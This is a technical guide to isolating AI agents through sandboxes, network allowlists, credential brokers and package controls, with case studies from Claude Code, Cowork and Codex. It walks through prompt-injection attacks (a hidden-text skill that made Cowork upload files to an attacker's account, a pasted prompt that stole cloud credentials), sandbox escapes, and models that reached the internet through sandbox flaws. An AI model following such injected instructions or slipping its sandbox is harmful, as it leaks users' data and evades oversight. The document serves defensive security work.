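Deleting a remote connector from the agent may not end the connector's access to a user's data. If a user has allowed the connector to read a calendar, the publisher's server may still hold a token, a digital key issued by the calendar service. To end that access, someone has to cancel the token at the calendar service.

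The office must then find out whether the malicious code ran. If it did, Zenity Labs advises treating both the agent and its machine as compromised. If the office finds only that someone installed the skill, it should investigate further and, unless it can rule out that the code ran, replace every password and key the agent could reach. For the copied Paperclip skills, the office could search its network records for requests to the attackers' server. If it keeps no such records, it may have to replace all those passwords and keys.

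## Isolating custom code

Suppose an accountant gives an agent a spreadsheet of expenses and asks for a chart of travel costs by month. The agent writes a short Python script, installs a charting library and runs the script. Nobody could have reviewed this script in advance, and pinning doesn't help because there is no approved version to compare it with. But the designer can still limit what the script can access while it runs.

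### Why approving each action gave way to isolation

A simpler approach is to show the user every command and wait for approval. Claude Code started this way. It could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic thought this workable because most users were developers, who can read such commands.

Approval fatigue appeared within weeks. The more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of prompts, but a perfectly careful user would do the same if 93% of the proposed commands were harmless. Anthropic doesn't give the share of harmful commands that users approved, which would be better evidence of carelessness.

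Anthropic then added a sandbox to Claude Code. Commands that stay inside it run without a permission prompt, and only the rest require one. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut the number of prompts by 84% in the company's internal usage. Other workplaces may see a smaller reduction, particularly if their work often needs the network. It has also not yet been shown that people judge the remaining prompts more carefully.

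Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting only helps if they notice the problem in time. Claude Code's "auto mode" hands approvals to a model. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, so Anthropic recommends using it inside a sandbox rather than in place of one.

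OpenAI faced a similar problem with Codex, which at first had no sandbox on Windows. Users had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read a file, or give Codex unrestricted access (Wiesen, *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*).

### Four kinds of isolation

Programs normally reach files, network connections and other programs through the kernel, the core of the operating system. They make a *system call* for each operation. The main kinds of isolation differ in how they handle these calls.

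With *process limits*, the script runs on the computer's ordinary kernel, which applies extra rules to the script. On Linux, bubblewrap gives the script its own view of the disk. Codex builds this view by making the whole disk read-only, then the project folder writable, then the project's version history inside that folder read-only again (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*). Linux's seccomp blocks system calls that the script shouldn't need. On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt enforces a profile of file and network rules. Any program that the script starts inherits the same limits. To escape, an attacker needs a mistake in the rules or a kernel flaw that the permitted calls can reach.

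A *user-space kernel* such as gVisor is an ordinary program that sits between the script and the real kernel. It handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. An attacker would usually have to exploit one flaw in gVisor and then another in the host's kernel. But some programs run more slowly under gVisor, and some don't run at all because it doesn't reproduce every feature of Linux.

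A *virtual machine* has its own complete kernel, and a program called a hypervisor gives it a share of the real hardware. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break the hypervisor or a virtual device, such as the network card, to reach the host. But if the machine shares a folder with the host, the attacker can use that folder without breaking anything else.

A *language-level isolate* works inside a single program. V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, can run many isolates in one process, each with its own memory. Code in an isolate cannot make system calls and can use only the functions that the surrounding program offers. An attacker who finds a memory bug in the engine may take over the whole process, including other customers' isolates, so operators often put limits on the process as well. The accountant's script would need a different engine or a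 special build, because V8 does not run Python directly.

| Kind of isolation | What an attacker must break | Start-up cost | Files within reach | Shared with the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The host's kernel, or a gap in the rules | Very low | The user's real files, as far as the rules permit | Kernel and disk |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | gVisor, then the host's kernel | That of a container | Those placed in the container | Kernel, but through far fewer calls |
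| Virtual machine | The guest's kernel, then the hypervisor or a virtual device | Highest, since a whole system must boot | The machine's own disk and any shared folders | Hardware and shared folders |
| Language-level isolate | The language engine, then any limits around its process | Lowest | None, unless the program offers a function for it | Process, engine and kernel |

Start-up time matters most when an agent needs a fresh environment for every command. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon, so process limits suit it well. A virtual machine's start-up delay is much easier to tolerate when the machine starts once and stays up for the whole session.

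### Anthropic's three designs

In a May 2026 account, Anthropic describes a different kind of isolation for each of three products. It argues that the choice of isolation should depend partly on whether the user can judge what the agent is about to do.

The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and deletes the files after each session. Users don't have to approve anything, and the code cannot access their computers. Anthropic's main concern is the conventional one of protecting its own infrastructure and protecting customers from one another. The design also limits what Claude can do, because Claude cannot access the user's files or earlier work.

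Claude Code has to work on the developer's own machine with the developer's own tools, so Anthropic limits what its processes can do, using bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Commands can write only inside the project folder, and they have no network access by default. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation page, they can still read almost the whole computer unless the user excludes certain folders. A malicious script could therefore read the developer's login keys, and only the network limit would stop it from sending them to an attacker.

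The sandbox has other gaps that a developer needs to know about:

- It covers shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files rely on the permission system instead, and when Claude controls the screen, it works on the real desktop.
- Some tools, such as Docker, don't work inside it, so the documentation suggests running them outside.
- If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again without one. An administrator can switch this option off.
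- If the sandbox cannot start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code displays a warning and runs the commands anyway. A company that depends on the sandbox should change this setting so that Claude Code refuses to run them.

These exceptions make some sense for people who can read a shell command, but much less for an accountant, who is closer to the typical user of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Anthropic gives the example of a one-line command that finds all temporary files and deletes them. Someone who doesn't know the syntax can't tell whether it will delete anything else.

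Anthropic therefore gave Cowork a virtual machine, whose limits always apply. The user chooses a folder to share and can make it read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. Passwords and keys stay in the host's keychain. At first the whole agent ran inside the machine, so no outside component could grant it an exception. But Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model and the user to the host and left code execution inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code.

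Two months later, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that the local version of Cowork confined the code less well than this account suggested. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that the guest had a writable connection to the Mac's whole file system, although Anthropic had written that only the chosen workspace and a settings folder on the host were visible to the guest. Only the guest's administrator account was supposed to use this connection, but the researchers gained administrator rights through a flaw in the guest's Linux kernel and could then read and change files all over the Mac.

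They didn't have to break the hypervisor. Anthropic had acknowledged that only two of the machine's six main isolation mechanisms would hold against an agent with administrator rights inside it, and the limit on files evidently wasn't one of the two. Sharing only the chosen folder would have removed this route. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users were exposed. Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix, but later versions run the code in the cloud by default. People who still run it locally remain exposed unless they tighten the settings.

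### Codex, Google's managed agents and Notion Workers

OpenAI made much the same choice for Codex as Anthropic did for Claude Code. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux. The sandbox turns the network off and limits writing to the project folder. A separate policy sets when Codex must ask before going beyond these limits.

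Windows had no equivalent, so Wiesen's team considered and rejected three existing features. AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, suits apps whose exact needs are known in advance, but Codex may run any tool a developer has. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have separated Codex from the developer's real project and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include it. Marking the project folder as "low integrity" would have let every low-integrity program on the computer write to it.

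The team instead created an artificial identity for the sandbox. Windows lets a sandboxed command write to a file only if both the user and this identity have permission. This restricted file writes, but blocking network access was harder. The first version set up the command's environment so that ordinary tools would send their traffic to a dead address, but a program could ignore those settings and open its own connection. Windows Firewall couldn't single out the sandboxed commands to block them because they still ran under the developer's account.

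In the current version, Codex creates two extra Windows accounts and runs commands under one or the other. The firewall cuts one of them off from the network. Setting this up requires administrator rights. The team also had to give the new accounts permission to read the developer's files, since Windows users can't normally read one another's folders.

OpenAI's cloud version works in two phases. First, a container installs the packages the project needs, with network access and any secrets this requires. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work offline by default. Hostile text that reaches the agent in this second phase cannot make it leak the set-up secrets, because they are no longer there. A malicious package could still act during the first phase, when the secrets and the network are available.

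Google and Notion both run code for customers, but with different defaults. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform overview* describes a sandbox that has no access to networks, outside systems or credentials until the developer grants it. Notion runs its Workers, small programs that can give an agent new tools, in a "sandboxed Node.js environment", where they can call outside services and use stored secrets. Notion's overview doesn't specify the kind of isolation. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, could sit inside a process sandbox, a container or a virtual machine, so a buyer comparing the two would need to ask what separates one customer's code from another's. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers who run agent code themselves to use isolated computing such as virtual machines, and to separate users who must not share data.

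### Mistakes outside the sandbox

Anthropic concludes that the standard components, such as gVisor and the hypervisor, have been dependable, while the software it built around them has failed. One group of failures occurred before the user had agreed to anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three such flaws in Claude Code. The most direct attack worked like this:

1. An attacker adds a settings file to a software project. The file defines a hook, which is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a certain point.
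2. A developer downloads the project to review a proposed change and opens it in Claude Code.
3. Claude Code reads the project's settings as it starts and runs the hook.
4. Claude Code asks whether the developer trusts the folder.

Check Point found that malicious project settings could run an attacker's command before Claude Code asked for the user's consent. The settings could also redirect Claude Code's traffic and steal the developer's key for Anthropic's service. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for consent before it reads or runs the project's settings.

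The fix still depends on the user's answer. A developer who opens a project to review it has a good reason to click "yes", and may not realise that this also accepts the hooks. Codex also makes its own settings folders inside the project read-only, so a command running in the sandbox can't change the rules for the next session.

Symbolic links cause another kind of mistake. These are files that point to another location, and most programs follow them automatically. Suppose the accountant shares a folder called Expenses, and a script creates a link there named "receipts" that leads to the accountant's private documents. If Cowork checks only the text of the path "Expenses/receipts", it will allow access, and the operating system will then open the private documents. Anthropic therefore warns designers to work out where a link leads before checking whether that location is allowed. The program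 must also make sure that nobody can replace the link after the check and before the file is used.

Claude Code had a related flaw before version 2.1.64. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail*, a sandboxed command could create a link that pointed outside the project. The command couldn't write through the link, but Claude Code's main process ran outside the sandbox and could. When that process later wrote to the link's path, it changed the outside file without prompting the user. Testing the sandbox alone would not have revealed the flaw, because the escape required both the sandboxed command and the unsandboxed process.

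Companies that tried Cowork raised a different objection, that the virtual machine separating Claude's code from the host also hides that code from their security teams. Many of them run software that monitors every program on an employee's computer for suspicious behaviour. The virtual machine appears to this software as a single process whose contents it cannot inspect. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company that must monitor every program as it runs may prefer process limits, even though they share more with the host.

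Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of Cowork's virtual machine. It says it did this because the servers were harder to audit inside the machine, updates to the machine broke the software they relied on, and some of them had to connect to programs on the host, such as a database. They now run like any other software the user installs, and administrators decide which ones to permit.

As a result, the virtual machine does not contain a malicious local connector, so users depend on whoever reviewed it. A technically capable office could restore some of the protection by starting the connector in its own process sandbox, which Anthropic's free sandbox software allows. This won't suit a connector that needs wide access to the host, but a calendar connector usually doesn't need that.

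### Packages that sandboxed code installs

The accountant's agent still needs its charting library. When it runs the install command, a package manager looks up the name in a registry such as PyPI, then downloads the package and everything it depends on. This brings strangers' code into the sandbox, and the agent may have chosen the package without anyone seeing its name.

Sometimes the model makes up the package name. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same programming questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. He checked the package names against the live PyPI and npm registries, using two methods for each registry and repeating the checks at least 12 hours later. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions, depending on the model, referred to a package that did not exist when the model wrote the answer.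 These figures, from November 2026, replace higher ones in earlier versions of the paper, which relied on outdated lists and counted some correct names as errors.

In a study that used the same questions on 2024 models, commercial models averaged 5.2% and open-source ones 21.7%. The best commercial models have therefore barely improved, while DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the new test, has caught up with them at 4.8%.

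An invented name is harmless until an attacker registers it, a practice known as *slopsquatting*. Anyone could have registered react-codeshift. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, so a single registration could affect customers of four AI companies, though the registries' rules block some names. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. After the test, somebody registered another of the suggested names with malware.

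Within six months, someone had registered only about 1% of the invented names, and publishing a list of names made no detectable difference. If the registered names come up as often as the others, between one in 2,000 and one in 2,800 package mentions would lead to one of them, and some of those packages may be harmless. But an attacker would pick the names that models invent most often, so the real exposure could be higher. It could also be lower for agents that search the registry before they install anything, because Churilov tested single answers rather than working agents.

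An attacker may not need to wait for a model to invent a package name by mistake. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes malicious skills that steer an agent towards a package the attacker has chosen. The rate at which models accidentally invent names is a poor measure of this risk.

Several tools check package names before anything is installed. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes one that extracts the names from a model's code and requests a new answer if any of them looks invented. If the model keeps failing, the tool passes the task to a different model. *PackMonitor* (2026) intervenes earlier, while the model is still producing the name. A check that only confirms that a package exists cannot catch an attacker's package once it is registered.

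An office can instead put approved packages in its private mirror and block the sandbox from every other source. An invented package name then fails to install, even if an attacker has registered it. If the mirror fetches missing packages from the public registry on request, however, it will deliver the attacker's package too. *Agent Sandboxing*, by the coding-agent company OpenHands, recommends copying only the necessary packages into the mirror and giving the sandbox no route to the outside, not even through a proxy. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in mid-2026, models in the company's internal tests exploited flaws in their sandboxes' package service and reached the internet through it.

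Even when a package is genuine, the agent may choose a bad version of it. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) compared code changes by agents and humans. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, more often than humans did. One likely cause, as with the abandoned MCP servers, is out-of-date training data. *YUL* (2026) presents a tool that blocks an agent from writing an outdated version into a project and gives it the latest version number. In tests on 60 coding tasks, agents that started with an outdated version switched to the latest release in 39 of 42 runs with Claude Opus and 52 of 54 with DeepSeek.

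Other people have had the least time to examine the latest release, so a tool that requires it conflicts with any waiting period for new releases. An office could resolve this conflict by having the tool accept the newest version that has passed its waiting period.

Once the office has chosen a version of a package, a *lockfile* can prevent it from changing. This file lists the exact version of every package in a project, including indirect dependencies, and in a strict mode the package manager installs only those versions. A lockfile doesn't help if the version first chosen was unsafe. Coding agents can often edit the lockfile, so a person or an automated check outside the sandbox should approve each change to it.

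Installing a package can run code that comes with it. npm may run a script from the package, and Python's package manager may run the package's build program. Users can set npm to ignore scripts and Python's package manager to accept only ready-built packages. Some legitimate packages then fail to install, so the office has to build those separately. These settings also don't stop harmful code that runs only when a program loads the package.

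A sandbox limits what such code can do at first. In the accountant's case, the code could read the expenses or falsify the chart, but a working sandbox would keep it out of the rest of the computer. Coding agents carry a further risk because they often install packages into the project folder. If the developer later runs the project's tests in an ordinary terminal, a package installed this way runs outside the sandbox with all the developer's permissions.

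## Limiting network access and credentials, and testing the limits

The accountant's sandbox needs to limit both file access and network connections. If it limits only file access, a malicious package can't open the accountant's private documents, but it can send the expenses to anyone. If the file limits also have a gap, such as a readable folder of login keys, the package can send those keys too.

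If the network is closed but the package can change any file on the computer, it can change files that other programs rely on. Those programs run outside the sandbox and have network access. Anthropic warns that a compromised agent could escape this way and regain access to the network.

Claude Code's sandbox gives commands broad read access by default, so an administrator may want to block reading from the user's home folder, except for the current project inside it.

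### Four levels of network access

Designers call the network traffic leaving a sandbox *egress*. They usually control it with an *allowlist*, which names what is permitted and refuses everything else. There are four common levels, from the strictest to the loosest:

| Level | When the accountant might need it | What could still leave |
|---|---|---|
| No network | The charting library is already installed | Nothing over the network |
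| Package mirror only | The script needs another library | Very little, if the mirror refuses uploads and never forwards requests |
| Named operations on named domains | The script must read exchange rates from one service | Whatever the permitted operation can carry |
| Named domains | The script uses many functions of one service | Anything that any function of the service accepts |

Coding products often offer a ready-made list of sites from which packages can be downloaded. OpenAI has one called "Common dependencies" for Codex in the cloud, and GitHub turns on a similar list by default for its Copilot coding agent. These lists belong to the fourth level, not the second, because they name public sites rather than a private mirror.

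The third level is the hardest to build. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a developer can limit Codex to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the types of web request meant for fetching information. This blocks ordinary uploads, but the code can still send data out by including it in the web address it requests.

Finer checks require reading the contents of each request. Claude Code's built-in proxy, the program that relays traffic out of the sandbox, can't do this because the contents are encrypted. It allows or blocks requests based on the site name that the code supplies, and Anthropic warns that code may be able to exploit this to reach sites that aren't on the allowed list. An office can substitute its own proxy that decrypts the traffic, checks it and keeps a log. That proxy also has access to every password that passes through it, so the office has to protect it well.

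Allowlists tend to grow. When a command in Claude Code's sandbox tries to reach a new domain, Claude Code asks the user, who can allow it permanently, so one hurried approval can weaken every later session. An administrator can make Claude Code refuse unlisted domains without asking. If GitHub's firewall blocks a request while Copilot is preparing a code change, GitHub instead adds a warning to the proposed change, so the reviewer can consider whether the agent needed the site or something was trying to send data out.

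### How files left Cowork through a permitted address

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview, a security firm demonstrated an attack that a list of domains could not stop. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes it in five steps:

1. A user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents.
2. The user uploads a Word file, found online, that claims to be a skill for property work. It contains hidden instructions in tiny white text.
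3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the documents with the skill.
4. Claude follows the hidden instructions and uploads the largest document to Anthropic's own file service. It uses an access key from the instructions, which belongs to the attacker's account.
5. The attacker opens that account and asks Claude about the document, which includes financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers.

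Data was exfiltrated from Cowork even though its sandbox "worked perfectly," as Anthropic later wrote. Cowork ran its code in a virtual machine that blocked almost every outside address, but the allowlist had to include Anthropic's service because the product can't function without it. The proxy let the data through because it was being uploaded to that address.

Cowork never asked the user to approve the upload. The user could have expanded the details of the command and found the attacker's key, but few office workers would know what to look for. Anthropic had advised users to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor agreed with Simon Willison that it was unfair to ask this of people who don't program.

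PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test, the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 also sent customer records to an attacker's account after reading a malicious guide. PromptArmor doesn't say how many attempts it made, so the tests show that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. The firm also says that Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in Claude's chat service before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

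*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded within days by preparing an update to Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic later described the fix, a second proxy inside the machine that intercepts all traffic to Anthropic's service. Each machine has a token for its own session, and the proxy passes only requests that carry this token, so it blocks requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere, which would be a less direct way to get data out.

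Anthropic put this check in the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers' programs, and the attacker's key was valid. However, code with administrator rights inside the machine, which Accomplish AI's researchers later gained, could presumably interfere with a proxy running there.

### What else a permitted domain allows

Anthropic now recommends thinking of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning that permitting a domain permits every function reachable through it. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. Cowork's allowlist was meant to let Claude connect to Anthropic's models, but it also let any program in the virtual machine upload files to any Anthropic account.

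Other popular services have the same problem. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives several examples:

| Entry on the allowlist | Why an office adds it | What an injected agent could also do there |
|---|---|---|
| The npm registry | To install packages | Publish private data as a package |
| GitHub | To copy public code | Upload data to a public project, or read further instructions from an attacker |
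| Google Docs | To read company documents | Submit data to a form that the attacker created |
| Every address under a cloud company's domain | To reach one storage folder | Send data to storage that the attacker rents from the same company |

Restricting the agent to requests that fetch data would not prevent the Google example either, because a web address alone can fill in and submit some forms. Listing the exact address of the storage folder is a simple remedy for the cloud example.

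Before allowing access to a domain, the office should find out who controls it and whether strangers can open accounts there. If they can, the office should check whether the service would accept an upload made with a stranger's key or deliver a submission to a stranger. A site that only publishes exchange rates would probably pass, but a general file-sharing service would not unless the office's proxy could confirm that each request used the office's own account, as Cowork's proxy now does.

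### An employee with a malicious prompt

A scanner or a cautious model might detect instructions hidden in a document, but malicious instructions may be harder to detect when the user enters them. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked something like "can you run this for me?" The employee pasted it into Claude Code. The prompt looked like a routine list of set-up steps, but one step instructed Claude to read the file holding the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address.

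Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft 24 times. That rate applies to one prompt on one model, and the test didn't measure how many employees would fall for the email.

Anthropic says its model-level defences rely on what the user seems to want. Here the user had supplied the instruction, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic also says a human contractor given the script would have done the same. Some contractors might have asked why a set-up task needed to send credentials to a stranger, but many people run scripts without reading them.

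Either a file limit that blocked access to the credentials folder or a network limit that blocked the transmission would have stopped the theft, regardless of what Claude or the employee believed. But a network limit that lets the user approve new domains would have been much weaker, because an employee who had just agreed to run the prompt might well have approved the address too.

After the exercise, staff posted the working prompt in Anthropic's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The team then added marked text to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

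### Keeping secrets out of the sandbox

Neither boundary has to protect a password that was never in the sandbox. Suppose the accountant wants the agent to fetch March's expenses directly from the company's accounting service, which requires a password. If the password is in the sandbox, every script and package there can read it. The office can instead use a *broker*, a program outside the sandbox that holds the password and makes requests on the script's behalf:

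1. When the task starts, the broker issues a temporary token. The token permits only the reading of March's expenses and expires after 30 minutes.
2. The script sends its request and the token to the broker, which is the only address the sandbox can reach.
3. The broker checks that the token is still valid and that the request asks only for March's expenses.
4. The broker adds the real password and forwards the request to the accounting service.
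5. It returns the figures to the script without the password.
6. When the task ends, the broker cancels the token.

The cloud version of Claude Code handles code repositories in much this way. The agent's copy of Git has a credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks this credential and the requested operation, such as whether the agent is pushing only to the branch set for the task. If the checks pass, the proxy attaches the user's real token and sends the request to GitHub. This setup also permits a named operation rather than a whole domain.

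A broker doesn't stop the agent from misusing a permitted operation. A compromised Claude Code could still send harmful code to the permitted branch, so someone should review the branch before merging it. In the accountant's case, a malicious package could still read the March figures once they arrived, so the network limit has to keep it from sending them anywhere else.

An early expiry helps most if someone finds a token later, for example in an old log. It does little during an attack, since a script can misuse a token within seconds. The damage then depends on what the token permits, so the office should issue a separate token for each task. If one token covered expenses, payroll and mail, a bad package in the charting task could reach all three. Cowork gives its virtual machine a token with reduced rights for each session, and Anthropic can cancel that token without affecting the user's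 own login.

If secrets are needed only during set-up, deleting them before the agent starts is simpler than running a broker. OpenAI does this with Codex in the cloud. Deletion doesn't work for the credentials to a service that the agent must use throughout the task.

The broker becomes an attractive target because it holds the real passwords. It is also likely to be custom software, like Cowork's faulty proxy. A broker that does only a few things is easier to check, so an office might start with one service and a short list of operations.

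### Credentials leaked by skills

Most leaks from skills are accidents, according to Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*. The team took a random tenth of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, one of the indexes in the earlier crawl by Liu and colleagues, and narrowed the sample of 17,022 in three stages:

1. Automated searches looked for code or instructions that handled credentials in a risky way. This left 3,156 skills.
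2. The team ran each of these in a container with fake credentials. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary request and three times on material containing a hostile instruction. Of these, 1,427 skills showed warning signs.
3. Three reviewers compared what each skill did with what it claimed to do. Sending a key to the service that the skill openly uses did not count as a leak.

The reviewers confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. They judged 83 of these skills malicious and attributed the leaks in the other 437 to carelessness. Many skills had more than one fault, for a total of 1,708.

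Developer carelessness caused 1,371 of the faults, and 1,007 of those (73.5%) involved printing sensitive information. Programmers often make a script print its keys or settings during testing, then forget to remove the line. An ordinary program might show that output only on the developer's screen, but agent software passes it to the model, so the key becomes part of the prompt. Hostile text in a later document could then cause the model to repeat the key.

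Another 249 faults, in 107 skills, were credentials that developers had written directly into the skills' files. These usually endanger the developer's account more than the user's, since anyone who downloads the skill can read them. Developers have to cancel an exposed credential, because deleting it from the files may not remove every copy. After developers removed credentials from 107 repositories, the same credentials remained in more than 50 copies that other people had made.

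Chen and colleagues say that 466 of the 520 skills leaked credentials during normal use, but their own records suggest a lower number. They classified 237 skills as leaking reliably only when the material contained an attack, which leaves 283 that leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs. Those 283 need fixing or removing regardless of what the agent reads, while the other 237 are dangerous mainly when the agent handles text from strangers.

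A broker would prevent many of the leaks that affect users, because a script can't print a password it never receives. The script could still print its temporary token, but that would be much less useful to an attacker. The study also recommends that agent software remove anything resembling a credential from a script's output before the model receives it. Such a filter will miss unusual formats and keys that a script has encoded, so it works better alongside a broker than in place of one.

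### A test procedure

A limit can fail even when an office has switched it on. In December 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) reported a flaw in sandbox-runtime, Anthropic's free sandbox software. The software did not properly enforce the network limit if a policy named no permitted domains, so an office that left the list empty to block all network access could have ended up with an open network.

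The fault appeared only when the list of permitted domains was empty, so a test with one permitted domain could easily have missed it. A single attempt to connect with the list empty would have revealed it. Version 0.0.16 fixed the problem. GitLab rates its severity as low, at 2.3 out of 10, but an office that relied on this setting to protect client records would have had good reason to worry more.

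Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models reached the real systems of three organisations during tests that everyone involved believed were offline. It says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the fault.

The office with the accountant's agent could test its limits in seven steps:

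1. **Write down what should happen.** Each limit becomes a statement that a test can prove false, such as "the script can read Expenses but not Payroll" or "the script cannot reach any address except the broker".
2. **Plant fake credentials.** The tester puts them where real ones might be, including settings files, the home folder and the environment variables that programs inherit. As in the study of leaky skills, each fake should contain a different marker, so that a leak can be traced to one place and one run.
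3. **Try the forbidden files.** A plain script attempts to read and write outside the permitted folder. The tester shouldn't just ask the agent to do this, because the model may refuse, and a refusal reveals nothing about the sandbox.
4. **Try the forbidden addresses.** The script attempts to contact a server that the office owns but has left off the allowlist. The tester first confirms that the server answers from outside the sandbox, since otherwise a broken server would look like a working limit. The test should cover an empty allowlist as well as the usual one.
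5. **Misuse the permitted addresses.** The script tries to upload a harmless file to each permitted service with the key of a second account that the office controls. This would have exposed the weakness in Cowork. The script should also ask the broker for something the token doesn't cover, such as April's expenses.
6. **Run the whole agent on hostile text.** The tester gives it ordinary tasks with planted instructions in the documents, then searches the network log, the files it wrote and the text returned to the model for the markers.
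7. **Repeat everything after each update.** This includes updates to the agent, the model, the sandbox, the connectors and the settings. Steps 3 to 5 are ordinary scripts, so a computer can run them automatically before the office releases an update to its staff.

The tests should run on a normal employee's computer. Claude Code combines the folder permissions in the company's settings with those in the user's own, so an employee may be able to write to more folders than the administrator's template allows. The tester should also remove a component the sandbox needs and check that the agent then refuses to run commands, because by default Claude Code runs them without the sandbox.

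### How much a clean result proves

A fixed rule should produce the same result each time, so one failure in steps 3 to 5 is enough to reject the configuration. A pass is good evidence that the configuration works for the exact case tested, but not for cases the tester didn't think of.

Step 6 is different because the model's behaviour varies from run to run. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all end without a leak is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. That gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*):

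| Trials, all without a leak | Highest true rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

An attack that fails in all 60 trials could still work about one time in 20. An attacker who tried it 14 times would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tried it 100 times would almost certainly succeed. Three trials, the number used in each half of the study of skills, can expose a skill that leaks often but are too few to rule out occasional leaks.

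The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks the agent will face. Sixty runs of one hostile document are weak evidence about a different one, and an attacker can keep rewriting a document until it works. The tester should therefore use many kinds of attack and count the results for each kind separately. Reaching 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs for every kind of attack, and the office would have to repeat them whenever the model changed. Removing the password or closing the address usually takes less work, and a few scripts can check after each update that it is still removed or closed.

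## What the restrictions cost in capability

Removing an action or closing an address also stops honest work that needed it. There are four main costs, and each has a different remedy:

- **Tasks nobody foresaw.** A customer asks the shop's agent to change a delivery address, but the designer listed only order lookups, refunds and prepared messages.
- **Steps combined in new ways.** The accountant's agent can look up one expense claim or one card payment at a time. It has no action that matches 400 claims against 600 payments.
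- **Services without an approved connector.** The travel agency keeps its invoices on its own website, and nobody at the office has reviewed a connector for it.
- **Delay.** Someone is reviewing that connector, but the accounts are due before the review ends.

Most experiments measure only the first two costs, because a benchmark normally supplies every service its tasks need and its agents don't have to wait three weeks for a reviewer.

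### Single calls compared with code

In early 2024, most agents called their tools one at a time. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested an alternative called CodeAct, in which the model writes a short Python program that calls the tools. They wrote 82 tasks, most of which needed several tools, in fields such as finance and travel planning. Each of 17 models tried the tasks in three formats: Python code, JSON (the usual structured format for tool calls) and plain text. A run ended when the model gave the right answer or had used ten turns.

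Code was the best format, or tied for best, for 12 of the 17 models. The strongest model, a late-2023 version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It needed an average of 5.5 turns with code and more than 7.5 with the other formats.

In a separate test of single calls, the same model did better with JSON (82.7% correct) than with code (76.7%), so code's advantage on the longer tasks probably came from combining calls. The ten-turn limit may have exaggerated this advantage, because an agent that makes one call per turn runs out of turns sooner. With more turns, it might have completed some of the tasks it failed.

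These models are long out of date, but newer tests have mostly produced similar results. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) reports that on tasks with many similar calls, GPT-5 improved from 71.9% to 96.9% when it wrote code instead of JSON. Only one model, GPT-4.1, did worse with code. At 48 calls, code used 3,535 tokens and JSON used 5,097, but with only a few calls code used more, because its instructions add a fixed number of tokens.

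Writing everything in one program can also introduce errors. When one call depended on the result of another, models wrote both calls in a single script and filled in the first result from their own knowledge instead of waiting for it. If that value is wrong, the second call runs with the wrong input.

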